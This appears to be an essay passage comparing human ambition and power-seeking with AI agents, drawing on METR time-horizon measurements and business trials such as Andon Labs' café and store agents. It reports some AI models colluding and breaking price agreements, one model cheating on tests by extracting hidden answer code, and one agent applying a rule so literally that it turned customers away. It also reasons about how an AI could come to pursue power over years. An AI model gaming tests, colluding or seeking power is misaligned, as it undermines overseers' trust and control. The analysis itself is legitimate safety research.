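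In Finland, achievement striving did not help predict who stood for election once leadership motivation was in the model. This counts against Bostrom's claim that power is useful for almost any long-term goal, which implies that people with ambitious goals should seek it more than others do. His defenders could answer that holding office takes a person away from other goals, since a physicist who enters parliament has to stop doing physics, whereas software can run as several copies at once. That answer is reasonable, but human data can't test it.

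Pinker also objects that a system that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and he thinks no advanced society would put it in charge. But a system could fully understand what people want without having the goal of providing it. And he assumes that people are good at judging whom to put in charge, whereas Anderson and Kilduff's students followed whoever sounded sure of the answer.

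I think, in short, that LeCun and Pinker are right about the drive and wrong about what follows from it.

A very capable AI system could have reasons to gain power even if it didn't want to dominate anyone, as long as it had goals that spanned years and could stick to them. It would have little reason to imitate human bullies, because their lack of generosity cancels out what they gain by aggression.

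### Four things ambition does for people

Motives help people gain power by leading them to do certain things. An AI system might do the same things for other reasons, or an operator might do them on its behalf.

| | Would an AI system need it? | Could an operator supply it? | Could the system do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting oneself forward | Only for roles nobody offers it | Yes, with one instruction | Yes, if people assign it a role |
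| Holding one aim for years | Yes, for positions that take years to reach | Partly, by repeating the goal and keeping records | Only if someone hands it power at once |
| Winning allies | Yes, where others can block it | Partly, with money and staff | Partly, if copies can do the work |
| Being accepted by those who grant positions | Yes, for any formal post | Yes, by holding the post and following its advice | Only by taking control without permission |

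In Finland, the wish to lead mattered most when people decided whether to put themselves forward, and fewer than 2% of adults there stand in local elections. This step matters least for AI, because a company can put an AI agent in charge of something whenever it likes. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser and email, so that it can carry out a task in steps. Getting an agent to show initiative once it is in the role is harder. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, put one called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that such agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts.

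Money can replace some allies, since staff will follow an agent's instructions if they are paid to, but rivals are not paid to cooperate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. One simulated year is too short to show whether an agent that breaks deals would lose its allies over a career.

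Acceptance is still a barrier. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But a minister could follow a system's advice on everything. Under Magee and Galinsky's distinction, the system would then have influence while the minister kept the power, but the difference would matter little if the minister never overruled the system.

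### Tasks that take people a week

Holding one aim for years is the hardest of the four to supply, and researchers have started to measure parts of it. The best-known measure is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

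A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a time horizon is only indirect evidence about persistence.

METR's results also suggest that trying again often doesn't help. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. More attempts would help only with the rest. People who persist through setbacks without ever changing their approach have the same problem, as Åstebro's inventors found.

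METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

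The week is only a rough guide to what the agents can do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The agents also do worse when success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

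Tasks inside AI companies are messier still. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work. The horizons are estimates, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

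An agent may also persistently pursue the wrong aim. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, pursuing a passing score instead of what the testers wanted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the resulting time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

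### Running a business for months

Business trials test persistence more directly, because an agent has to remember what it has ordered, promised and decided. In Andon Labs' first simulation, Vending-Bench, every model had runs that went wrong. In these runs, according to The Decoder, the agent usually assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the task. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, with five runs per model, and Epoch AI notes that it adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent.

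*MerchantBench* is more informative because it includes people. Eight models ran a simulated online shop for 365 days, in 48 runs based on 98,843 real product records. Problems with suppliers showed up at once, but their effects on orders came later, so an agent had to revisit its earlier decisions. The best model ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

AI agents have done worse at running real businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, $21,000 and a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, permits and wholesale accounts and advertised for staff. It then bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in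 sales. Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, because records of old orders no longer fit in it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still losing money and had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, had a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the dismissal, someone had to remind Luna of a lateness policy it had written. People can also talk an agent out of its aim. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

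The newest trial used stronger models for a much shorter time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes how three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece:

| | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it took the least action. It applied a rule about delivering within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it asked for human help 21 times. The three-day trial is better evidence about initiative than about persistence, since few human founders would make a profit in that time either.

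None of the real trials compared the agent with a human running the same business, and many cafés fail under human owners. Still, the failures have something in common. Mona and Luna kept the overall goal, which their operator had written into their instructions, but lost track of the smaller commitments that served it, such as an order already placed or a rule already announced. Duckworth advised being stubborn about the highest goal and flexible about the lower ones, but these agents dropped lower goals without deciding to.

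### Months against decades

Mona's seven months in charge are far shorter than the 16 years for which McClelland and Boyatzis followed managers at AT&T. AI time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, look closer to reaching that scale. If they double every 3.6 months, a one-week horizon would grow to about 20 years of work (1,000 40-hour weeks) after ten doublings, which would take about three years.

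That calculation is not a forecast, because nobody can time people on a large set of 20-year tasks, and the trend comes mostly from work that a computer can check. By contrast, it may take a decade to tell whether a minister's decision was wise.

Much of a politician's career also consists of meetings, speeches and campaigns that take hours or months, rather than a single 20-year task. Similarly, METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The politician's activities are connected by their aim and by a memory of who promised what to whom. An agent with a fairly short time horizon might therefore manage something like a career, provided it had much better records than Mona's.

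An operator could supply part of this persistence by storing the goal and the records outside the model. This would be necessary because companies replace their models every few months, and an aim lasting 20 years would need to pass through dozens of them. The arrangement is closer to how a company or a church keeps a purpose as its members come and go than to how one ambitious person does, so studies of individual grit and leadership motivation are a poor guide to how well it would work.
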